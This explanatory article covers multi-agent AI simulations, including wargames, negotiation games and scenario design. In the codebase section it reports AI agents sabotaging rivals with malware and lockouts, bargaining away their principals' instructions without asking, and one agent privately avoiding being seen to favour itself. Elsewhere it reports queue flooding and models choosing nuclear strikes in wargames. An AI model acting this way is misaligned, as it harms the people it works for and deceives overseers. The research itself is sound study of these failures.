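# Simulations with several AI systems: competition, cooperation and collusion in shared environments

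## What a stakeholder simulation is, and what changes with several AI systems

In a stakeholder simulation, parties with different interests act out a decision or conflict while someone records what they do. People, simple scripts or language models can play these parties. A stakeholder is any party whose interests the outcome affects, whether or not it can act in the simulation. For example, when two shops agree on a price, their customers are stakeholders too.

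*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces the method to Prussian wargames of the late 18th century, with later versions in business, medicine and politics. In newer simulations, some of the parties are AI systems acting on someone's behalf. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli describes two linked changes as companies deploy more agents. Conversations between one model and one user give way to interactions among many agents and people, and mostly cooperative interactions become mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

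The term "stakeholder simulation" has no settled meaning. Northeastern University's *Critical AI Evaluation With Color-Coded Analysis* describes a class in which students interview stakeholders played by an AI and find that the simulated stakeholders tend to praise ideas that needed harder questions. In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models*, Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025) give the roles to language models and then let a human user take them on. Most of what follows concerns three uses: exercises in which people play governments and companies, language models that stand in for people, and tests that place one AI system among simulated customers, suppliers or colleagues.

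### People playing governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build very advanced AI. The four teams are the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, every team invents up to two policy actions and divides its research capacity among AI projects. No team sees the others' choices until all have committed, and a team can keep some of its moves secret even then. A facilitator decides the outcomes of all the moves together, using judgement and dice rolls.

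*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing one another. Spying was widespread, and the theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how much safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with serious research capacity defected. In almost all games, the facilitator also offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting for safety reasons, but no team took it. Some teams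 paused development earlier, and those games often ended better.

The exercise is useful for forming hypotheses about how rivals behave, but not for estimating how often they behave that way. The races are partly a product of the design, since the designers built the game so that companies run ahead unless governments act early. The three facilitators also helped design the game, ruled on the players' free-form moves and co-wrote the paper, and their written game records cover only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups came by word of mouth from circles already interested in AI strategy and AI risk. This recruitment does strengthen the finding that nobody waited, because these players knew the safety arguments.

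### Language models in place of people

Gao, Xu and Dao (2024), in *Multi-Generative Agent Collective Decision-Making in Urban Planning*, used AI agents in place of people. The agents discussed a hypothetical choice between low-income housing and a shopping mall for a 14-acre site in Kendall Square, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Eight agents running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo each received a prompt describing one stakeholder, such as a student, a resident, a local business, a property developer or an advocate for people on low incomes, with details drawn from interviews in the neighbourhood. Another agent played the government. It opened the discussion, passed each statement on to all the others and then called for a vote from 0 to 10 on each proposal. Gao and colleagues ran each version of the simulation three times.

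Most agents rated the housing highly and the mall low. The gap was wide for the advocate and the urban planner, and narrower for the developer and the local business. This pattern is plausible, but Gao and colleagues checked it only against their own expectations, not against votes by the people of Kendall Square. They also noticed two problems that should concern real planners. The agents gave way to one another more easily than committed residents would, although their prompts told them to argue from their own interest. They also seemed to share one moral outlook, averse to injustice, whatever their role.

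Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared simulated citizens with real people. They put eight policy questions from Korean national surveys to 640 simulated citizens. With their main model, the share choosing a given answer differed from the human share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. The simulated citizens matched the survey on which of two groups favoured a position more in 49 of 110 comparisons, which is no better than chance. Jang and colleagues then built agents from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Over a three-day session, the real panel's support for resuming construction barely changed, from 59.3% to 59.2%. After simulated deliberation, a majority of agents favoured stopping construction with each of the six models tested.

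In the discussions Jang and colleagues ran among simulated citizens, the agents replied to one another and often changed sides, so the transcripts read like real debates. But when the researchers reran the discussions without letting any agent see the others' contributions, the groups reached nearly the same final positions as before in five of six models. A lively transcript is therefore not enough to show that agents in a simulation influence one another, and researchers need to test for that influence.

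Some projects don't claim to be realistic. *AGORA* (2026) simulates deliberation over transit planning, in which language-model agents go through rounds of proposal, critique, voting and revision. Its stated goal is controlled sensitivity analysis, or measuring how much the outcome changes when the set-up changes, rather than realistic behaviour.

### One AI system under test

In Vending-Bench, a single language-model agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025), a talk that presented no experiments, proposed a much larger version of this idea. A developer would run a whole training process in many simulated worlds, each with its own simulated actors and a short program that defines failure, and count how often the resulting AI system fails.

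Here the AI plays itself, and that changes how to judge the simulation. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language-model agents are less averse to losses than people and discount future rewards more steeply. These differences are errors if the model stands in for a human shopkeeper, but not if the model runs the shop itself. Its suppliers and rivals will then have to deal with an impatient shopkeeper, so the impatience is a finding. In that case the tester needs an agent that matches the system somebody would really deploy, with the same instructions and tools, whether or not it behaves like a person.

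Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), who develop software for such scenarios at Google DeepMind, sort them by purpose in a similar way in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*. An Evaluationist wants a fair test of AI systems, a Simulationist wants a faithful model of the social world, and a Dramatist wants a good story. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that no single scenario can serve all three purposes equally well. A scenario can still combine purposes, for example by testing an AI shopkeeper with customers played by language models, in which case only the customers have to resemble people.

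### Several AI systems that choose for themselves

From here on, "multi-agent" describes a stakeholder simulation in which two or more of the parties are AI systems that choose their own actions. No script fixes those actions in advance, and each system chooses based on what it observes and on its goal, which may be a reward or its principal's instructions. A second AI-run vending machine across the corridor would count as such a party, but a simulated supplier working from a fixed price list would not. Kendall Square was not multi-agent in this sense, because the software only spoke for the parties, who were a student, a developer and their neighbours.

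Such parties share an environment, so one agent's actions change what the others can observe, do or gain. They may compete for customers, divide up a job, or bargain, as in negotiation games where each party holds a private score sheet. Game theory provides the terms for describing all of these, and a small invented example can introduce them. Two AI agents, A and B, each run a shop and set either a high or a low price. Each cell of the table gives A's daily profit, then B's.

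| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A charges low** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

The numbers are payoffs, which measure how well each party does in a given outcome by that party's own standards. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions. For a single day it is just a price, but over many days it can depend on what has happened so far.

On a single day, if B charges the high price, A earns 10 by matching it and 14 by undercutting it. If B charges the low price, A earns 2 with the high price and 5 with the low one. A does better with the low price either way, and the same holds for B, so both charge low and earn 5. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Yet both sellers would earn 10 if both charged high. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest kind of social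 dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting (here, charging the low price) but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Charging the high price is cooperation only from the sellers' point of view, since customers, who are not included in the table, pay more.

Shops set prices more than once, however. In a repeated game the same parties play the same table round after round, and each can respond today to what the other did yesterday. Suppose a payoff one round later is worth δ times as much as a payoff now, with δ between 0 and 1, and suppose B charges high until A undercuts and low for ever after. If A also keeps its price high, it earns 10 every round, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. If A undercuts, it earns 14 once and 5 in every later round, worth 14 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Staying high is at least as good when

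10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 5δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 4/9. If both sellers are at least that patient and both follow B's rule, the high price is an equilibrium, and neither has to send the other a message. An agent that discounts the future more steeply will undercut. Charging low for ever remains an equilibrium as well, so the table alone cannot tell an observer which of the two will come about. (If both sellers know which round is the last, the argument for the high price unravels: each undercuts in the last round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on to the start.)

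An agent can find its strategy through reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial, error and reward. In a very simple version, it keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and, after each try, moves that estimate some of the way towards the payoff it just received. Suppose A values the high price at 10 because B has been charging high. B then switches to low, and A receives 2. If A moves its estimate a tenth of the way, it now values the high price at 9.2. The estimate fell because B changed its action, even though A repeated its own. When several agents learn at once, which is called multi-agent reinforcement learning, each is part of the others' environment, so the values each agent is trying to learn keep changing, partly because of its own behaviour. Language-model agents mostly adapt by rereading the history of the game in their memory and reasoning about it, while their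 underlying model usually stays fixed.

This is why a test of one agent is not enough by itself to predict what several will do. If a patient agent plays against a script that always charges the high price, its best reply is the low price, which earns it 14 a round. Two copies of that agent cannot both earn 14, because no cell of the table gives 14 to both. Against a script that always charges the low price, the best reply is again the low price, but it earns 5. Against a rival that charges the high price until someone undercuts it, the best reply is the high price. The same agent produces three different records, and which one carries over to a real market depends on how the other agents respond to it and how it responds to them.

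Something similar holds for people. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices were poor at forecasting decisions in a conflict when told to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups who played the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real parties' decisions.

The gap also appears when agents are not competing. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) lists miscoordination, conflicting actions, and errors that spread from one agent to the next as failures that may stay hidden when agents that share a task are tested singly, but it does not measure them. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that with one small model, Llama 3B, approval rates varied by up to 59 percentage points depending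 on the order in which the agents took their turns. It reports similar effects consistently across model sizes. Its agents worked in sequence and had nothing to compete for, so the result concerns how agents are arranged rather than their strategy, but testing a single agent would not have revealed it.

Single-agent tests are still useful. Tilli, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is sceptical of testing language models on more prisoner's dilemmas, because the game is probably in their training data and a change of framing can alter how they play even when the payoffs stay the same. She proposes measuring properties of individual agents, such as how far they discount the future or whether they keep commitments when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and separately working out how each property affects group outcomes. Researchers can do most of the measuring on one agent at a time,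 but they need scenarios with several agents to establish the effect on the group.

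## How to build a scenario with several AI agents

Three farms pump water from one reservoir, and each farmer has put an AI agent in charge of their pump. The reservoir starts full, at 100 units. Every season, each agent chooses how much to draw, up to its pump's limit of 25 units. The water left over doubles before the next season, up to a maximum of 100 units. A nearby town also drinks from the reservoir, which a regulator oversees. This made-up example is small enough to work out by hand, but fisheries and other commons have the same structure.

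### The game underneath

Researchers usually write such a scenario down as a partially observable stochastic game. "Partially observable" means that an agent may see only some of what is going on, and "stochastic" means that chance can affect what happens next. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020) lists the parts as

⟨S, N, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, {Oᵢ}⟩,

where i stands for any one of the agents.

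| Part | Meaning | In the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | water level, season, past draws and messages |
| N | the number of agents | three |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | draw any whole number of units from 0 to 25 |
| P | the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | no chance involved: the next level is twice what remains, up to 100 |
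| Rᵢ | the reward of agent i | units its farm receives, less any fine |
| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i could make | water levels, draws, messages |
| Oᵢ | the probability of each observation | a fixed rule, such as "the level and your own meter" |

Researchers call an agent's strategy in such a game its policy. A policy can depend only on what the agent has observed and done so far. Those observations may or may not include the other agents' actions, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Conflict is possible because the agents have separate reward functions. If they all shared one, they would have nothing to compete for.

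Suppose first that only one farm has an AI and that simple scripts run the other two pumps, drawing 16 units each. The scripts take 32, so the AI can draw 18 and still leave 50, which doubles to 100. It can do this forever. If the scripts draw 25 each instead, they take 50, and the reservoir lasts only if the AI never draws anything.

Now give the other two farms AIs of their own. The table shows the water level at the start of each season.

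| Season | All draw 16 | All draw 18 | All draw 25 | One draws 25, two draw 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 92 | 50 | 86 |
| 3 | 100 | 76 | 0 | 58 |
| 4 | 100 | 44 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each farm takes 16 units, together they take 48 and leave 52, which is enough to refill the reservoir every season. If each takes 25, they take 75 and leave 25, so the second season starts with 50 units and the farms drain it. Each farm has then received 25 units plus a third of 50, or about 42. Farms that take 16 pass that total in the third season. The column for 18 matters most for testing, because one AI among scripts could take 18 sustainably, but three AIs that each take 18 empty the reservoir in the fourth season.

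The farms are tempted to overdraw because of how they share the water. While the reservoir has room, a unit left in it becomes two units next season. A sole owner would keep both. But if all three farms drain the reservoir next season and split the water equally, the farm that left the unit gets back only two-thirds of a unit. An agent therefore has reason to hold back only if it expects the others to do the same.

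### What the builder has to decide

The formal game leaves many details unspecified, including whom each agent acts for. A farmer who wants the biggest harvest this year gives an agent a different goal from a farmer who hopes to leave the land to her children, so the builder has to write out each principal's instructions. The townspeople have a stake in the water level but no pump. Language models can play them and complain when the level drops, but the complaints have no effect unless an agent's instructions or the regulator's rules take them into account.

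Whether water is scarce depends on the numbers in the scenario. If a pump could move only 16 units, the agents could not deplete the supply. If the remaining water tripled each season, they could safely draw 22 each.

What the agents see affects whether they can respond to one another. In the last column of the table, the second season opens at 86. An agent that drew 16 can work out from this that the other two took 41 between them, but not which of them overdrew. If the meters were public, it would know that too.

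Agents that can talk might agree to draw 16 each, or two of them might secretly make a deal without the third. The builder has to decide whether messages are public or private, how long they can be, and whether agreements are enforced. Agents' choices can also depend on what they believe about one another. An agent that knows the others are copies of itself, with the same instructions, has a reason to expect them to draw what it draws. If they do, drawing 16 is better than drawing 25 in any game of three seasons or more. An agent that believes the others are people or unfamiliar AIs doesn't have that reason. If the builder doesn't tell the agents who the others are, they will guess, and the researcher won't know what they guessed.

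The order of moves matters when water runs short. Suppose 50 units are left and all three agents ask for 25. If they move at the same time and the software divides the water equally, each gets 16⅔. If they take turns, the first two get 25 each and the third gets nothing.

The length of a simulation can reverse its result. The farm that draws 25 units a season while its neighbours draw 16 collects 75 units over three seasons and at most 2 more in the fourth, after which the reservoir is dry. Drawing 16 would have given it 64 units after four seasons and 80 after five, so overdrawing yields more over four seasons but less over five. Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues (2025), in *NegotiationGym*, found a different effect of length when two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o haggled over a laptop. The agents did not know the turn limit, so they could not plan for it. The price limits always left room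 for a deal, and with 20 turns every negotiation ended in one. With only 10 turns, some negotiations failed in every version of the experiment.

The scenario also needs numbers for enforcement. Suppose the regulator sets a limit of 16 units and inspects one farm at random each season. A farm that draws 25 gains 9 units and has a one-in-three chance of being inspected, so the fine has to exceed 27 units to deter an agent that considers only its average result for that season. The fine also has to count in the agent's own goal, because a fine paid by the farmer won't deter an agent whose instructions mention only water.

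Finally, the builder needs two sets of scores, one for the reward each agent pursues and one for what the researcher measures, such as total water drawn, the gap between the farms, or the number of seasons in which the town had enough to drink. Mixing them up is risky because if the builder tells the agents to protect the town, a well-supplied town shows mainly that they can follow instructions.

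### Negotiating with private scores

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) turns a classroom exercise into a negotiation between six language-model agents. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. The other parties are the ministry that would pay a grant, the city's governor, an environmental group, a workers' union, and neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists. The five issues are the grant, the location, the environmental impact, compensation for the other cities, and hiring rules. Each issue has three to five options, and a deal consists of one option per issue, so there are 720 possible deals.

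Every agent has a private score sheet, with a maximum of 100, and a minimum score it must insist on. Eventix's ideal deal is worth 100 to Eventix but only 19 to the ministry, whose minimum is 65. One possible compromise combines a grant of £1.5 billion, a mix of onshore and offshore building, precautions for seals and whales, £200 million in compensation, and one union job for every non-union job. Eventix gets 64 (its minimum is 55), the ministry 76, and the neighbouring cities 48 (their minimum is 31). The environmental group gets only 47, below its minimum of 50. Moving all the building onshore raises the group's score to 70 and lowers Eventix's by 8 points, which leaves Eventix one point above its minimum. No agent can see these effects directly, because each has to guess the others' scores from what they say.

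A deal passes if at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry, reach their minimum. Of the 720 deals, 55 meet this condition and only 12 satisfy all six parties. Eventix opens with its ideal deal, and then the agents take 24 turns in random order, four each. On each turn, an agent sees the last six public statements, reasons in a private scratchpad, makes a public statement, and writes itself a secret plan for its next turn. At the end, Eventix makes a final proposal.

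Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the agents one of three roles. Cooperative agents should prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal. Greedy agents should maximize their own score while still aiming for agreement. A saboteur gains more from no deal than from any deal, and its instructions suggest isolating one party by backing deals that party will oppose. No agent learns the others' roles.

When OpenAI's GPT-4 played every role and all the agents were cooperative, 81% of the games ended in a valid deal, compared with 20% for the older GPT-3.5. A single greedy agent on the side that wanted limits on the project lowered GPT-4's rate to 57%, and a greedy Eventix lowered it to 27%. With a saboteur, the rate was 63% when it chose its own victim and 58% when it was assigned one. The assigned victim also did worse in the final deals. These models are several generations old, so the percentages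 don't describe current models. Each setting had 20 runs, enough to show that a greedy Eventix substantially lowers the rate, but not enough to be confident that 63% differs from 81%.

A builder can set a scenario's difficulty. When Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the minimum scores in their game so that only 17 deals could pass, GPT-4's success rate fell to 30%. The prompt made an even larger difference. In the original game, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the researchers asked for. Results from such a game therefore reflect both the model and its instructions.

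### Four AI companies and their models

In a more complex open-source simulation from 2026, four AI companies compete to build very advanced AI. Claude makes the decisions for Anthropic, GPT for OpenAI, Gemini for Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's chat model for DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year. The United States and China also appear, but no model controls them.

Each company holds compute (chips and the electricity to run them), capital and influence. Part of its income is its influence multiplied by its compute. The rules themselves favour whoever is ahead, because a company with more compute earns more and can buy more compute. Each company also has four value scores, for how far ahead it plans, how open it is, how much risk it tolerates and how democratic it is. Each score can change by at most five points a turn.

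On each turn, a company can take up to two of seven actions. It can buy compute, speed up its country's infrastructure, invest capital, build influence, publish a narrative that shifts any company's values, damage a rival's influence, or lobby its own government. It can also send the other companies short messages. The turn has six phases:

1. The countries' supply of compute grows, and scheduled events take effect, such as new tariffs or a breakthrough in AI safety research.
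2. The four models write out their reasoning and propose actions without seeing one another's proposals.
3. A first jury checks each proposal against the company's character and resources. A company can revise twice before it loses its turn.
4. The software carries out the actions, and scales back purchases if a country runs short of compute.
5. A second jury scores the prosperity of the world and the conduct of each company.
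6. A third jury updates the two countries' values, and the software calculates the overall scores.

Claude, GPT and Gemini make up all three juries, so DeepSeek is the only one of the four companies without its own model family among the judges. This is separate from the question of whether such juries can be trusted at all.

The designers ran the simulation dozens of times, but only for three turns each, and they describe their findings as preliminary. The companies became more open after the safety breakthrough and hoarded resources when governments took partial control of compute. Runs with more messages had higher prosperity scores, but in the current version the companies always tell the truth about their actions, so these runs can't show what happens when messages may be false. The scoring rule also had a large effect. The companies held back in the race for compute when conduct counted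 for more, and bought and invested when resources counted for more. Three turns may also be too few to show the later consequences of a strategy. After three seasons, a farm that overdraws from the reservoir is far ahead of its neighbours, with 75 units against 48, but the water has almost gone.

### Free-text actions and the game master

The four companies choose from a menu, and the agents in Aberdeen have to express every deal as a choice among fixed options. Real agents can do things that no builder thought of. Letting agents describe their actions in free text allows for this, but then something has to determine the results. In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, a language model does this as the game master, a role from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player narrates the world and rules on what the others try to do.

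*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. An agent writes what it intends to do. The game master decides what happens as a result, given the current state of the world, and writes a short statement of the event. It then updates the "grounded variables", which are the quantities the experiment has to track, such as money or votes. It works out who would have noticed the event and sends observations only to them. If an action breaks the rules, the game master tells the agent that the action was invalid.

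Agents that describe their actions in their own words can produce episodes that a menu of numbers could not. Suppose a farm's agent writes, "I'll run the pump at night and take 30 units before anyone notices." The pump can move only 25, so the game master rejects the action, and the agent tries again with 25. The game master records that the pump ran overnight and lowers the water level by 25. It decides that the neighbours were asleep but that a townsperson heard the engine, so the townsperson gets an observation and the other farms do not.

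The drawback is that another model's judgement now shapes the result. If the game master always assumes that someone hears the pump, secrecy will fail in every run for reasons unrelated to the three agents. Language models can also make arithmetic mistakes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled with the arithmetic when they served as jurors in the four-company simulation, though newer models did not. It is safer to track the water level in plain code and have the game master rule only on events that the code can't cover. Vezhnevets and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper on the Concordia library that a builder can hard-code some features, leave others to the game master, and have the agents act simultaneously, in turn or whenever they like.

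A scenario can also restrict what agents write. The agents in *Doing Things with Words* (2025) also run in Concordia but answer multiple-choice questions. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) lets agents write freely but divides the simulation into scenes, each with a fixed place, cast and set of events, to preserve the procedure of a laboratory experiment. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object to fixed tasks because agents in a real society would change the rules and institutions around them. The farms, for instance, might set up a water board. The objection is fair if a small scenario is treated as a model of society. But a test of particular agents should start with fixed tasks, because if the rules change differently in every run, it is very hard to tell what caused a difference between two runs.

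### The comparisons a design needs

Suppose the three AIs empty the reservoir in the second season. The cause could be rivalry or bad arithmetic, and the researcher can find out which by giving one AI all three pumps. If it settles at about 50 units a season, it understands the reservoir, and the problem is how the agents deal with one another. The run with scripted neighbours also helps separate these causes, because if an agent can't find the draw of 18 there, no other agent caused the failure.

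To learn what effect the messages have, the researcher stops the agents from sending them and changes nothing else. Jang and colleagues did something similar with their simulated citizens and found that the debates had hardly mattered.

Different models need to be tested together as well as separately. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play Eventix, one of six parties in a negotiation, and GPT-4 play the other five, the success rate dropped from 81% to 50%. GPT-3.5 often proposed deals below its own minimum, which failed even when every other party was satisfied. Copies of one model may also share a habit that the models in a mixed group would not.

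In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of players more systematically. They report on a contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for scenarios such as haggling, a strike and an alliance between two villages. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so differences in rank came from the teams' designs. The organisers tested each design both in the minority among other players and with its own copies in the majority. On the reservoir, this would mean one tested AI with two background players, then two tested AIs with one. Smith and colleagues also left rewards out of the formal game and scored an agent by how many of the players ended up cooperating. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a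 simple "rational agent". Several participants reported that their agents did much better on the practice scenarios than on the unseen ones, which is a good reason to keep some scenarios back for testing.

A role can give an agent an advantage, so the agents should swap roles. In the four-company simulation, Claude improved the most relative to its starting point, but it always ran Anthropic, and Anthropic's starting position could explain the result just as well. There are 24 ways to assign four models to the four companies, and six ways to assign three AIs to the three farms. Mangla and colleagues found that role mattered even when the same model played both buyer and seller. They added a coach that advised an agent between negotiations, and coaching helped the buyer more than the seller.

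Each of these comparisons needs repeated runs, because the same agents can behave differently each time. If the reservoir runs dry in 12 runs out of 20, the estimated failure rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The runs should also vary in details that ought not to matter, which Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend because language models can be very sensitive to wording. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 rename the parties and issues in their original game without changing its structure, the success rate changed little, from 81% to 86%. If the three farms drew 16 from a reservoir but 25 from a shared grain store with the same numbers, the difference would reflect the story rather than the incentives.

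## Competition between AI agents: rivalry, conflict and sabotage

In competition, an agent gains at a rival's expense within the rules. For example, a farm might draw 25 units a season from a shared reservoir, which leaves less water for its neighbours but doesn't interfere with their pumps. In conflict, an agent acts to stop a rival, for instance by switching off a neighbour's pump. Agents can also harm one another by accident, as when one misreads its own meter and drains the reservoir. The neighbours run short of water in all three cases, so a researcher who sees only the water level can't tell which one happened.

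Undercutting a rival's price is ordinary competition. In the pricing game with two shops, A's low price cuts B's daily profit from 10 to 2, but B can still open the next day and lower its own price. But the aim also matters. If A sold at a loss to force B to close, it would be using the low price to stop B from competing.

An agent that floods a shared queue may be interfering by accident, competing, or engaging in conflict. Suppose several agents send jobs to a computer that can run only a few at a time, and one agent resends its request every second. If it has no information that others are waiting, the interference is accidental. If it has that information and pushes ahead because nothing forbids it, it is competing. If its goal is also to keep the others out, that is conflict. A tester could check for conflict by guaranteeing the agent a place in the queue. An agent whose only goal was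 to get its jobs done would then have no reason to keep resending, so continued resending would suggest that it aimed to block the others.

Locking a colleague out of a shared computer is conflict, because the colleague can no longer act. Conflict can be legitimate, as when a security agent shuts out an intruder. It is sabotage when an agent damages another's work or access without authority. In war games, a single move can be both competition and conflict, because the rules permit attacks.

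### A flooded queue

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with the company's Claude models. In one, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

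Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, since agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. An agent that sends 30 requests a second can get ahead of slower ones, but if every agent does it, none of them gains an advantage and the system fills up with requests, even if no agent is hostile to the others.

The size of the loss is unclear, because Anthropic gives figures for a single run and doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled. If the limit was close to 117, the agents mostly wasted effort, but if it was much higher, they also kept one another's work from getting done. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on a protocol, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

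### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's codebase experiment produced open conflict. Three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different programming language. In one episode the target languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. Nobody told the agents about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

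The orders contradicted one another, so at most one agent could finish its task. At first, an agent could replace another's version by accident, just by following its own instructions. But every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals'. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and planted malicious software, some of it disguised as another agent's. One agent running on Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It reasoned that this might hurt real colleagues, but that the alternative could be an endless fight that left the system unusable.

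Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | one agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | all but one agent refused to take part any further |
| Truce | all three agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Unsettled | the conflict was still going on when the episode ended |

Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. According to Hyrax, a company blog, 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6 ended by force. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

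In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. They left apologies in notes and in the messages attached to their code changes, removed their malicious programs and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says that the Mythos models "often" locked the others out before settling. Hyrax makes the stronger claim that they "typically" attacked first.

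In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute by agreeing to measure how well the application performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. The Rust agent proposed an objective test, while noting in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win. It also warned itself not to be seen choosing a measure that favored Rust. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the codebase.

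Such a contest turns conflict into competition under agreed rules, which is clearly better than sabotage. But the losing agents also stopped following their instructions. Suppose one manager had asked for Go because her staff already knew it. A speed test would be irrelevant to her reason, and her agent would have bargained away her request without asking her. The truces that ended with a call for human help were better for the people behind the agents.

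The high truce rate could also have more than one cause. In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a reader wonders whether Mythos 5's cooperation emerged by itself or Anthropic trained it. The results don't show which. A model trained to make peace with copies of itself might do less well with unfamiliar agents, while one that had learned to ask why others were in its way might do well with both.

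### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers tested language models in simulated military crises before testing them in shared codebases. Kenneth Payne of King's College London summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were much more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

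In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline within the story and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

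Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. It picked the action from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides committed before either saw the other's choice. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made the action more escalatory, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

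The table shows wins and losses, leaving out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude built trust by doing what it announced while the stakes were low, then usually went further than it had announced once it reached the nuclear options. GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. In a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover, launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

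The deadline may be only part of the explanation. As in the repeated pricing game, a known last round removes a reason to hold back. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, players were told that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success required taking decisive nuclear action first. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

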